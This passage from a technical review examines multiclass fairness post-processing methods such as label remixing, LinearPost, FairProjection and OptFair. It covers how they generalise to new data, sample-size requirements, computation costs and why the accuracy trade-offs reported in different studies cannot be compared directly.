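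The estimates are averages over very different datasets, and adding them up can mislead. For the mildest settings, the regression predicts a 13% loss of accuracy under the classwise criterion and an 11% gain under demographic parity. But remixing cannot raise accuracy when the classes are equally common and each label is already the best guess. The two objectives are identical when all groups and classes are the same size, so the 0.11 loss under the weighted objective must come entirely from the other datasets.

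### Why did the stricter criterion cost less?

With three groups, accuracy was 0.08 higher under term-by-term equalized odds than under the classwise version, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.11. With two groups, the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. The three-group result looks impossible if the groups have the same mix of true classes. In that case, any classifier that satisfies the term-by-term criterion also satisfies the classwise one, so the linear program's best solution under the classwise criterion cannot be worse.

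The most likely explanation is that the groups' class mixes differed slightly. They were meant to be equal, but if the software drew each person's true class at random, they would differ by chance. In three equal groups of 333 people with equally common classes, a class's share would typically differ between two groups by about three percentage points. As shown earlier, any such difference, however small, adds a condition to the classwise criterion that has little to do with fairness. There is one extra condition with two groups and usually two with three groups. For three classes, those two conditions hold only if the classifier separates every class from the rest equally well. That would explain why the oddity is clear with three groups and barely visible with two.

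A second possible explanation is that half of the corrections used the weighted objective, which maximises the mean rate of correct prediction, so a solution that is better by that measure can have lower accuracy. This could contribute, but the effect would have to be very large. If the class mixes were equal, the term-by-term criterion could not give higher accuracy under the unweighted objective, or under the weighted one when the classes are equally common. Its whole advantage would have to come from the remaining third of the corrections, which used the weighted objective with unequally common classes, and it would have to average at least 0.24 there.

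Putzel and Lee's two formulas for the false detection rate cannot explain the result, because both give the same rate for groups with identical confusion matrices and class mixes. A software fault is harder to rule out. *Fair classification through linear programming*, the page by scotthlee that accompanies the published code, mentions that the optima in one plotted example are "not truly optimal", and that good solutions can be hard to find with many classes, unbalanced classes or large disparities. This is weak evidence of a fault, because it concerns a single plot.

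### Four real datasets

For the real data, Putzel and Lee trained a random forest on each dataset, with the protected attribute among its inputs. They corrected the predicted labels for term-by-term equalized odds with the weighted objective. The four tasks were:

- whether law graduates passed the bar exam the first time, the second time or not at all, with white and non-white graduates as the groups;
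- whether people had used cannabis in the past year, before that or never;
- which of five weight categories a person belonged to, with men and women as the groups;
- which of three levels of impairment a Parkinson's patient had, judged mostly from voice recordings, again with men and women as the groups.

They first fitted and tested each correction on the same people. They then used five-fold cross-validation: they solved the linear program on 80% of the records, applied the mixing matrices to the other 20%, and repeated this until every record had been tested once. The base classifier's labels stayed fixed throughout. Each cell in the table gives the figure before correction, after correction on the same people, and after correction on new people.

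| Dataset | Records | Accuracy (%) | Mean rate of correct prediction (%) | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 88, 88, 83 | 36, 34, 33 | 0.11, 0.00, 0.01 |
| Parkinson's | 5,875 | 93, 91, 82 | 92, 89, 78 | 0.04, 0.00, 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 74, 71, 61 | 67, 63, 52 | 0.07, 0.00, 0.16 |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 78, 73, 41 | 78, 73, 42 | 0.05, 0.00, 0.07 |

On the people used for fitting, the correction removed the gap and lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. On new people, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 37 points, and the gap between groups widened in three of the four datasets. For cannabis use, the average gap more than doubled. This gap is an average over all nine entries of the confusion matrix, so some entries must have differed by more than 0.16.

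Putzel and Lee report "minor drops in accuracy" in their abstract and say that the approach enforces fairness when the dataset is large relative to the number of classes and groups. Only the bar exam data met this condition. In the slides for their workshop talk, they conclude more bluntly that the method works well with enough data to estimate the probabilities reliably, "but fails on out-of-sample data otherwise".

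On the bar exam data, the correction did equalize the groups, but there was hardly any predictive information to preserve. With three classes, a classifier that ignores its input has a mean rate of correct prediction of one third. The random forest's mean rate was 36%, and the corrected classifier's was 33% on new people. The random forest was right 88% of the time overall, which is possible with so low a mean rate only if the largest class makes up roughly 85% of the sample or more. A classifier that gave everybody that one label would be perfectly fair, match the corrected classifier's mean rate, and exceed its overall accuracy of 83%.

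In a further experiment, Putzel and Lee relaxed the fairness constraint in steps of 0.01, for all four criteria, and measured how much predictions worsened for the people used for fitting. For three datasets, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the inequality allowed. Requiring exact fairness worsened the Brier score by at most about 7.5 percentage points. Putzel and Lee caution that their random forests were only mildly biased, so they expect predictions to worsen more for less fair models. Predictions worsened most under the criterion they label equalized odds, which in their tables means the classwise version. That fits the explanation of the oddity above, since nothing forced the class mixes to be equal in the real data.

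### Correcting differences that arose by chance

The linear program works on estimated error rates. Each column of a group's confusion matrix comes only from people who belong to that group and that true class, and such a combination, or cell, can be small even in a large dataset. A rate p estimated from n people has a standard error of:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 0.3 and 20 people, this is 0.10. The true rate could easily be 0.2 or 0.4.

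Suppose the classifier wrongly puts 30% of urgent patients in the routine queue in both group A and group B. In a sample of 20 urgent patients from each group, it happens to make this mistake for eight in A and four in B, so the estimated rates are 0.4 and 0.2. To equalize them, the program might change half of A's "routine" predictions to other classes. On new patients, the rate of this mistake would then be 0.15 in A and 0.30 in B. The correction would create a gap that didn't exist before and change many correct predictions.

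This explains how disparity can rise in datasets with small gaps to begin with. The obesity data have an average of 149 people for each combination of sex and weight category. With cells of that size, two groups with identical true rates would still show an average gap of about 0.025 by chance. The measured gap before correction was 0.05, so a good part of what the program removed may have been noise. Requiring exact equality makes this worse, because the program must then cancel every chance difference. A tolerance helps only if it is wide compared with the sampling error. Over a quarter of cross-validation samples from this dataset, with about 119 people per cell, would show a chance difference of more than 0.1 in at least one of the five rates of correct prediction.

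Sampling error explains the lost accuracy less well. In each cell, the accuracy of the remixed labels is a weighted sum of the estimated rates, with weights between 0 and 1, so it can fall on new people only by as much as the fitting sample's mix of predictions differed from the true mix. That difference averages at most about six percentage points for a sample the size of the obesity data and one point for a sample the size of the Parkinson's data. But for obesity, accuracy was 32 points lower on new people than on the fitted people, and for Parkinson's it was nine points lower.

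Something else contributed unless the programs fitted on 80% of the records were already much less accurate than the one fitted on all of them, which seems unlikely. The way the records were divided may be one cause. If they were stored in order of class or patient, and the folds followed that order, the folds would differ from each other by far more than chance. In the obesity case, Putzel and Lee suspect unbalanced classes or the small sample. Whatever the cause, the accuracy figures for new people probably overstate how much accuracy is lost to remixing when the fitting sample resembles the people whose labels are remixed.

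### How large a sample is large enough?

Putzel and Lee leave this question to future work. For a single rate, the formula above gives a rough answer. Reducing the standard error of a rate of 0.3 to 0.01 takes 2,100 people in the cell. With three classes and two groups there are six cells, so a balanced sample would need 12,600 people. With 28 classes there are 56 cells, and the total rises to 117,600. Real samples are unbalanced, so they need to be larger for the rarest cell to reach 2,100. Xian and Zhao used about 55,000 biographies for their 28-class correction, which is roughly 980 per cell on average but far fewer for women or men in occupations where they are uncommon.

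The program does not estimate one rate, however. It fits many at once and then picks the solution that looks best on the sample, which invites overfitting. Xian and Zhao prove a limit that takes this into account for LinearPost, their score-based correction. Let N be the number of people in the fitting sample, C the number of classes, K the number of cells (classes times groups) and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If the scores are exact, the largest gap between groups on new people is at most:

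α + constant × (1 / share of the rarest cell) × √((C × K × log C + log(K / δ)) / N)

Because the constant is unspecified, a designer can use the formula to compare problems but not to calculate how many people are needed. With two groups, C × K × log C is about 5.5 for two classes (2 × 4 × 0.69) and about 5,225 for 28 classes (28 × 56 × 3.33). The main term scales with the square root of this product, so for the same number of people it is about 31 times as large with 28 classes as with two. Including the second term, at a 5% chance of failure, lowers the ratio to about 23.

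The share of the sample in the rarest cell widens the difference further. Even if all cells are the same size, each holds a quarter of the sample in the small problem and one fifty-sixth in the large one, which multiplies the ratio of 31 by 14, to about 430. Since the bound shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, keeping it constant would take about 185,000 times as many people. The simple calculation for a single rate requires only 14 times as many. The bound surely overstates the number needed, because it has to hold even for the worst possible data, and the simple calculation understates it because it leaves out the fitting.

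The same theorem limits the loss of accuracy, and this limit also loosens as the tolerance shrinks. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, once the tolerance was small, tightening it further often reduced the gaps on the fitting sample but not on new people. They attribute this partly to overfitting, because a strict tolerance forces the weights to follow the sample more closely, and say that more data would help.

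### Other evidence that fairness can fail to carry over

The same problem appears in later studies of other methods, though mostly with two classes. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold method to 21 combinations of model and dataset. Correcting for demographic parity narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05. Correcting for equalized odds succeeded most clearly on a dataset of law graduates' bar passage, where the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.06 for logistic regression and from 0.52 to 0.02 for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. For farm loans, the gap for gradient boosting rose from 0.07 to 0.18.

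These results suggest that Putzel and Lee's correction may have worked on the bar exam dataset partly because that dataset had the widest gap before correction, as well as being their largest. When the true gap is small, most of the difference that a correction removes is noise. Narla's farm-loan result may also have a second cause. The correction set its thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which made the model predict default much more often and so left more room for the groups to differ.

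Narla also measured the harm from the mistake described earlier, fitting a correction to the model's own training records. On data about students' mathematics results, this mistake widened a random forest's demographic-parity gap from 0.24 to 0.36, while choosing the thresholds on held-out records reduced it to 0.01. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which fit their training records less closely, choosing thresholds on held-out records gave smaller improvements than choosing them on training records. Putzel and Lee avoided the mistake but still lost fairness on new people. Holistic AI instructs users of Putzel and Lee's method to solve the linear program on the entire dataset, which leaves no data for checking the result.

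Small cells distort the measurement of fairness as well as the correction. In Narla's test data on criminal defendants, seven people were Asian and one was Native American. Before correction, the equalized-odds gap for gradient boosting was 1.0, the largest possible value, but it was 0.30 among groups of at least 30 people. When smaller groups were excluded, the correction for demographic parity narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 high-disparity cases instead of 9. For equalized odds, a minimum size should apply to each combination of group and true class, because 30 people divided among five classes leave about six for estimating each rate. Excluding small groups makes the figures more stable but leaves the classifier's treatment of the people in them unchecked.

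An auditor can instead report how uncertain each gap is, often by using the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random samples drawn from the original one. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the resulting confidence intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups. Noise can also make methods impossible to compare. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* left its results for equal true positive rates out of its discussion of sample size because they varied too much.

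Fairness can also weaken on new data when it is built into training. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks with fairness penalties and found wider gaps between groups on new data than on training data, especially when there was little training data. With some penalties, this difference was twice as large as with ordinary training. Their theoretical limit for equalized odds, like Xian and Zhao's, depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and true class. The argument extends to several classes. The number of classes does not appear in the limit, but splitting the same people into more classes makes the smallest combination smaller, which loosens the limit in practice.

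Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. For one method that aims at demographic parity, this cut the gap between men and women on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 with 2,500 training records, but only from 0.056 to 0.042 with 250. Balancing the batches helped least with the smallest training sets because it doesn't add new records for a small group.

When remixing fails because of severe bias or unbalanced classes, Putzel and Lee suggest combining it with changes to the data or the training. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar combination for equalized odds on Brazilian exam records and American income data. They trained a model with a fairness penalty until its gap fell below a set level, between 0.10 and 0.20, and then applied their score-based correction. The combination brought slight gains in some cases but generally performed between the two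 methods used alone.

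## What accuracy do score-based corrections give up, and does fair training do better?

Corrections that use scores should lose less accuracy than label remixing. Researchers have tested LinearPost, FairProjection and OptFair on tasks with more than two classes. With four or five classes, FairProjection and OptFair removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. OptFair's loss rose steeply with more classes and groups. Researchers still disagree about whether training a fair model from the start would preserve more accuracy, and most of the evidence comes from two-class problems.

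### Income bands and occupations

Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost on two multiclass tasks without giving the model anyone's group. The first task was to predict which of five income bands a person belonged to, using US census data with 1,664,500 records and five racial groups. The second was to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, using 393,423 short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. The base classifiers were logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network for income, and a fine-tuned version of BERT, an early language model, for occupation. They tested on 30% of each dataset and averaged the results over five repetitions.

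The published results are curves of accuracy against disparity. LinearPost had the best curve of the post-processing methods in most cases, especially on these two tasks, but its accuracy fell faster at strict tolerances.

For multiclass equalized odds, LinearPost could not be compared with another correction, because Chen and colleagues' rule handles only two classes and FairProjection ran out of memory. LinearPost's multiclass lead over other corrections was therefore shown only for demographic parity and multiclass equal opportunity.

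The remaining method compared with LinearPost was adversarial training, a training-time method. One network is trained to predict the class while a second is trained to predict the group from the first network's internal features, and the first is also trained to make the second's predictions fail. Training-time methods could reach higher accuracy than LinearPost, but in most cases, particularly with several classes, they could not reach the same low disparity. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the optimisation, because the two networks' conflicting objectives make adversarial training unstable, whereas software can solve LinearPost's linear program exactly.

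For the occupations, they summarised disparity as the root-mean-square gap over all 784 entries of the confusion matrix. As the earlier 28-class example showed, that figure can be about 0.015 even when one entry differs by 0.30, so a good curve on this task doesn't rule out a serious disparity in one occupation.

### What the computation costs

LinearPost solves a program with two inequalities for every entry of every group's confusion matrix. The table shows how long Xian and Zhao took to solve the program for equalized odds at a tolerance of 0.001, using a commercial solver on a cloud server. The ranges cover different base classifiers.

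| Task | Classes | Groups | People used for fitting | Fairness inequalities | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | 16 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Census income, two bands | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | 16 | 5.7–6.2 |
| Census income, five bands | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | 250 | 77–88 |
| Occupations | 28 | 2 | 55,080 | 3,136 | 2,826 |

With five income bands, equalized odds has five times as many inequality constraints as multiclass equal opportunity and took four to five times as long to solve. With 28 occupations, it has 28 times as many and took 68 times as long. Seeing the whole trade-off requires solving the program again for each tolerance. Applying the fitted rule to a new person takes only a small matrix calculation.

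FairProjection's memory problem probably comes from the size of its matrices. Alghamdi and colleagues' algorithm uses a matrix for each person, with one row per inequality and one column per class. For the occupations, that is 3,136 × 28 = 87,808 numbers per person, or 4.8 billion in total. For the five income bands, the matrices are small, but one step multiplies each by its own transpose, and holding all the results at once would take 7.3 billion numbers. Each row of the original matrices has only one nonzero entry, so more memory-efficient software could probably avoid the failure.

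Training-time methods can be much slower because they train the model repeatedly. Alghamdi and colleagues timed several methods on about 1.4 million exam records with two classes. Reductions, a method by Agarwal and colleagues, was the slowest at 224 minutes because it trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data. FairProjection took between 11 and 12 minutes, including training the base classifier. Three older corrections took between five and eight minutes, but each produces a single classifier instead of a choice of trade-offs.

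### Brazilian exam scores

Alghamdi and colleagues also built a multiclass test from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. The model predicts which of five bands a student's humanities score falls into, using demographic information and questionnaire answers about the student's circumstances. They sampled 50,000 students and compared white and Asian students with everyone else. The model's inputs included which of these two groups the student was in.

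FairProjection substantially reduced the disparity with a very small loss of accuracy. Adversarial training also lost little accuracy but reduced the disparity less. FairProjection started from a logistic regression with 33.6% accuracy and adversarial training from a network with 30.7%, so the researchers plotted each method's change from its own starting point.

A small loss of accuracy is less reassuring when the base classifier is this weak. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the logistic regression improves on that by only 13.6 percentage points. Losing one point would remove about 7% of its advantage over guessing.

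The disparity measure can also miss unequal errors. For each class, it averages the gap in true positive rates and the gap in one-vs-rest false positive rates, then takes the largest average over all classes and pairs of groups. The earlier triage model would score zero despite its unequal errors. FairProjection can constrain every entry of the confusion matrix, but this measure cannot show whether it succeeded.

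In a two-class test on a survey of American high-school students, FairProjection lowered the same measure from 0.17 to 0.04 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Hardt and colleagues' method was fairer still, but it lost four points. It had no tolerance setting, so it had to aim for exact equality.

### More groups and more classes

Zhang and colleagues tested OptFair on three multiclass tasks: the exam scores, the five income bands and about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They did not give the model each person's group. They compared OptFair with LinearPost, FairProjection and FRAPPÉ, a method by Tifrea and colleagues that trains a small extra module to adjust a finished model's predictions. OptFair generally had the best curves.

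The experiment, however, used uncalibrated base scores for every method, to test the corrections in their original form. That may have put LinearPost at a disadvantage, because it relies on calibrated scores. OptFair also uses estimated probabilities, so its results may have been worse too. The experiment doesn't show which method would perform best after calibration.

A further experiment gives numbers for term-by-term equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues made the photograph task harder in stages by combining up to three attributes (being young, being male and having black hair) to form groups, and up to four others, such as smiling and having a big nose, to form classes. They compared an uncorrected neural network with OptFair's post-processing and training-time versions. Each cell gives accuracy, then disparity.

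| Groups, classes | Independent equalities | Uncorrected | Post-processing | Training-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 12 | 75.8%, 0.146 | 75.2%, 0.056 | 75.2%, 0.059 |
| 4, 8 | 168 | 63.5%, 0.437 | 60.9%, 0.083 | 58.5%, 0.091 |
| 8, 16 | 1,680 | 56.3%, 0.714 | 46.4%, 0.260 | 48.9%, 0.348 |

With two groups and four classes, the correction removed more than half of the disparity and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. With eight groups and 16 classes, the largest task, it lowered accuracy by 9.9 points and still left a disparity of 0.26, about five times the tolerance of 0.05. That task has 128 combinations of group and class. The training set of about 120,000 photographs would have an average of roughly 940 per combination, and the rarest combinations must have far fewer.

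Some of the lost accuracy may come from OptFair's reward for randomness rather than from fairness. This reward can lower accuracy by up to τ log C. Zhang and colleagues chose between τ values of 0.02 and 0.05, which with 16 classes allow losses of up to 5.5 and 13.9 percentage points, respectively, even without a fairness constraint. These are worst cases, but they are large enough to matter when the measured loss is 9.9 points.

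### Can a correction match fair training?

The theoretical case for post-processing rests on the result, described earlier, that correcting ideal scores can match any fair classifier built from the same information. Real scores are not ideal, and critics argue that correcting them can therefore lose substantial accuracy.

According to Xian and Zhao, Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that post-processing can do worse than fair training when the model family is too limited to represent the true probabilities. In an invented example of how this can happen, two groups are the same size, half of each is positive, and the model may use only one of two yes-or-no features. The first feature matches the true label for 95% of group A but only 50% of group B. The second matches it for 70% of both groups. Each feature is wrong equally often for positives and negatives.

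Ordinary training chooses the first feature and discards the second, because the first is right 72.5% of the time overall and the second 70%. But the first feature doesn't help predict the class of anyone in B, so every correction that satisfies equalized odds is trivial and has an accuracy of 50%. Having scores instead of labels doesn't help, because everyone in B has a score of 0.5. Fair training chooses the second feature and gets 70% accuracy in both groups, with equal error rates.

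If the model could use both features, its scores would distinguish members of B by the second feature, and a correction could do at least as well as fair training. Globus-Harris and colleagues gave a more general condition in 2023. As Xian and Zhao describe it, post-processing matches fair training if the base scores are multicalibrated with respect to the family of models. Roughly, the scores must be right on average within the sets of people that models in the family can pick out. The scores in the example don't meet this condition, because 70% of the members of B whose second feature is "yes" are positive, but their score is 0.5.

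As explained earlier, correcting the labels of the most accurate rule in Tang and Zhang's example can give only a trivial classifier, although a fair classifier with 60% accuracy exists. The underlying scores retain the information that the labels lose. In the first group, they are about 0.75 for people with the feature and 0.58 for people without it; in the second, they are about 0.09 and 0.47. A correction that uses these scores can reach 60% accuracy. The example is therefore an argument against correcting labels when scores are available, but a much weaker one against post-processing in general.

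Cruz and Hardt found post-processing at least as good as every other method they tested on tabular data. Xian and Zhao take this as a sign that ordinary training usually produces good enough scores. That seems reasonable for boosted trees and similar models, which can combine many features, but less so for a model deliberately kept simple.

All four of these results concern two classes. The ideal-score argument extends to more classes, as the theorems behind LinearPost and OptFair show. The danger of a limited model remains too, since a multiclass model can also fail to use a feature that is needed for only one group. Cruz and Hardt's finding that this danger is rare in practice doesn't automatically extend to more classes.

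### The multiclass evidence

Zhang and colleagues' photograph experiment is the most direct multiclass comparison under equalized odds, because it uses two versions of the same method. The two versions are almost tied with four classes. With eight classes, the score-based correction is fairer and more accurate than fair training. With 16, it is fairer but less accurate. The table has no margins of error, so small differences may be noise.

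In their results for demographic parity, fair training was both more accurate and fairer than the correction on one task. With five income bands and a tolerance of 0.001, fair training had an accuracy of 47.0% and a disparity of 0.026, compared with 44.3% and 0.055 for the correction. On the photographs, the correction was more accurate (73.8% against 71.5%), with nearly the same disparity. On the exam scores, fair training was more accurate (29.6% against 27.5%) but less fair.

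The income result may have occurred because neither version had access to a person's race when making a prediction. The training-time version used the recorded race of people in the training data, while the correction used estimated probabilities of race. When those estimates are poor, satisfying the constraint according to them does not make the actual rates equal.

Xian and Zhao's comparison does not quite settle the question either. On the multiclass tasks, adversarial training was the only training-time method they tested, because the version of Reductions they used handles only two classes. The training-time methods also learned from more data than the base classifier, because Xian and Zhao reserved part of the data for fitting the corrections but gave the training-time methods both parts. On the occupation task, the base classifier learned from 56% of the biographies and adversarial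 training from 70%. On the two smallest datasets, both with two classes, the training-time methods had twice as much data as the base classifier. The extra data may explain some of their higher accuracy.

As noted earlier, combining fair training with a correction brought little benefit. Zhang and colleagues explain that fair training changes what the model learns about people, while a correction changes only its outputs. Another reason, based on the ideal-score argument, may be that a model trained under a fairness penalty discards information the correction could have used.

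### Exponentiated gradient for several classes

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, published in March 2026, extends Reductions to more than two classes. The method gives each fairness constraint a penalty weight and raises the weights of those that the current classifier violates most. It then finds the label for each person in the training data that would best serve accuracy and fairness under those weights, which may not be the person's true label. It trains an ordinary classifier on the new labels, updates the weights and repeats. The final classifier is a random mixture of all the classifiers trained along the way.

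The researchers tested the method on seven multiclass datasets with ten-fold cross-validation and logistic regression as the base classifier. Each cell in the table gives the figure for ordinary training, then for the version of the method that enforces equalized odds. The gap in correct predictions is the largest difference between groups in the true positive rate for any class. The average-odds gap is the paper's measure of equalized odds.

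| Dataset | Accuracy | Gap in correct predictions | Average-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 0.606, 0.605 | 0.217, 0.154 | 0.129, 0.082 |
| Community crime | 0.474, 0.447 | 0.519, 0.393 | 0.344, 0.244 |
| Drug use | 0.687, 0.692 | 0.359, 0.324 | 0.217, 0.191 |
| Law school | 0.666, 0.688 | 0.105, 0.078 | 0.073, 0.051 |
| Obesity | 0.668, 0.648 | 0.573, 0.368 | 0.316, 0.209 |
| Parkinson's | 0.473, 0.479 | 0.352, 0.156 | 0.239, 0.160 |
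| Wine quality | 0.454, 0.464 | 0.155, 0.058 | 0.125, 0.034 |

Both gaps narrowed on every dataset. Accuracy rose on four datasets and never fell by more than 2.7 percentage points. Average training time increased from about two seconds to about ten.

The remaining gaps are often large, though. After fair training on the obesity data, the rate of correct prediction for at least one weight category still differed by about 0.37 between age groups. The biggest relative improvement was on wine quality, where red and white wine stood in for protected groups, but the model's mean rate of correct prediction over four classes was only 0.27, and guessing would give 0.25. A classifier that gives nearly every example the same label will have small gaps between groups, even though it predicts poorly.

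The average-odds gap is also a poor measure of equalized odds. It adds the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates without taking absolute values, so opposite differences cancel. For any class, half the sum of a group's two rates is the share of the group that would be assigned to that class if half the group truly belonged to it. The measure therefore compares how often the groups receive each prediction, which is closer to demographic parity. This may explain why the method's demographic-parity version had a smaller average-odds gap than its equalized-odds version on three of the seven datasets.

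The study's results for label remixing are hard to believe. After Putzel and Lee's correction, accuracy on the contraceptive data fell from 0.606 to 0.384, and the average-odds gap rose from 0.129 to 0.654. On the community-crime data, accuracy fell to 0.207 and the gap rose to 0.561. The drug-use data show the same pattern. A correction can make a classifier useless, but a classifier that ignores its input treats the groups alike. Predictions that are both close to guessing and extremely unequal therefore suggest a mistake in fitting or applying the correction. In Putzel and Lee's own tests on new people, the correction did much less damage.

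DEMV, the method that alters the training data, came closer to the new method and did best when the base classifier was a random forest. The study did not include LinearPost, FairProjection or OptFair, so it shows that fair training can work with several classes, but not that it works better than correcting scores.

### Why the costs cannot be ranked

These papers measure disparity differently, so their accuracy losses are not directly comparable, such as 0.6 points for OptFair on four classes and 2.7 for exponentiated gradient on community crime. The table applies their disparity measures to the two-class example from the beginning, where groups A and B are the same size, A has true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and B has rates of 0.6 and 0.3.

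| Measure | Where it is used | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in any entry of the confusion matrix | Xian and Zhao, income | 0.20 |
| Root-mean-square gap over all entries | Xian and Zhao, occupations | 0.16 |
| Average of the true and false positive gaps, without signs | Alghamdi and colleagues | 0.15 |
| Largest distance from the rate in the whole population | Zhang and colleagues | 0.10 |
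| Average of the true and false positive gaps, with signs | *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* | 0.05 |

The same classifier scores four times as high on the first measure as on the last. The methods' tolerances also limit different quantities. In LinearPost, a tolerance of 0.05 limits the gap between any two groups to 0.05. In OptFair, the same tolerance limits each group's distance from the whole population, so two groups can differ by up to 0.10. FairProjection's tolerance applies to a ratio, and the classifier in the table would need a tolerance of 0.33.

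The methods' inputs also differed in these tests, since FairProjection had the group and LinearPost and OptFair did not. Knowing the group usually improves both the base classifier and the correction, so a method that has it can appear to give up less accuracy for reasons unrelated to its design.

Accuracy figures are not comparable just because they come from the same dataset. Alghamdi and colleagues tested FairProjection, and Zhang and colleagues tested OptFair, on Brazilian exam scores in five bands. FairProjection started from a model with 33.6% accuracy and lost very little, while OptFair's correction had 27.5% accuracy. But the FairProjection test used logistic regression on a sample of 50,000 students and measured equalized odds, whereas the OptFair test used a neural network on about 1.4 million records, and its 27.5% is for demographic parity at a tolerance of 0.001. The six-point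 difference could come from any of these choices. To compare the methods, a designer would have to apply them to the same base scores, with the same information about groups, and measure accuracy at the same disparity on the same new people.
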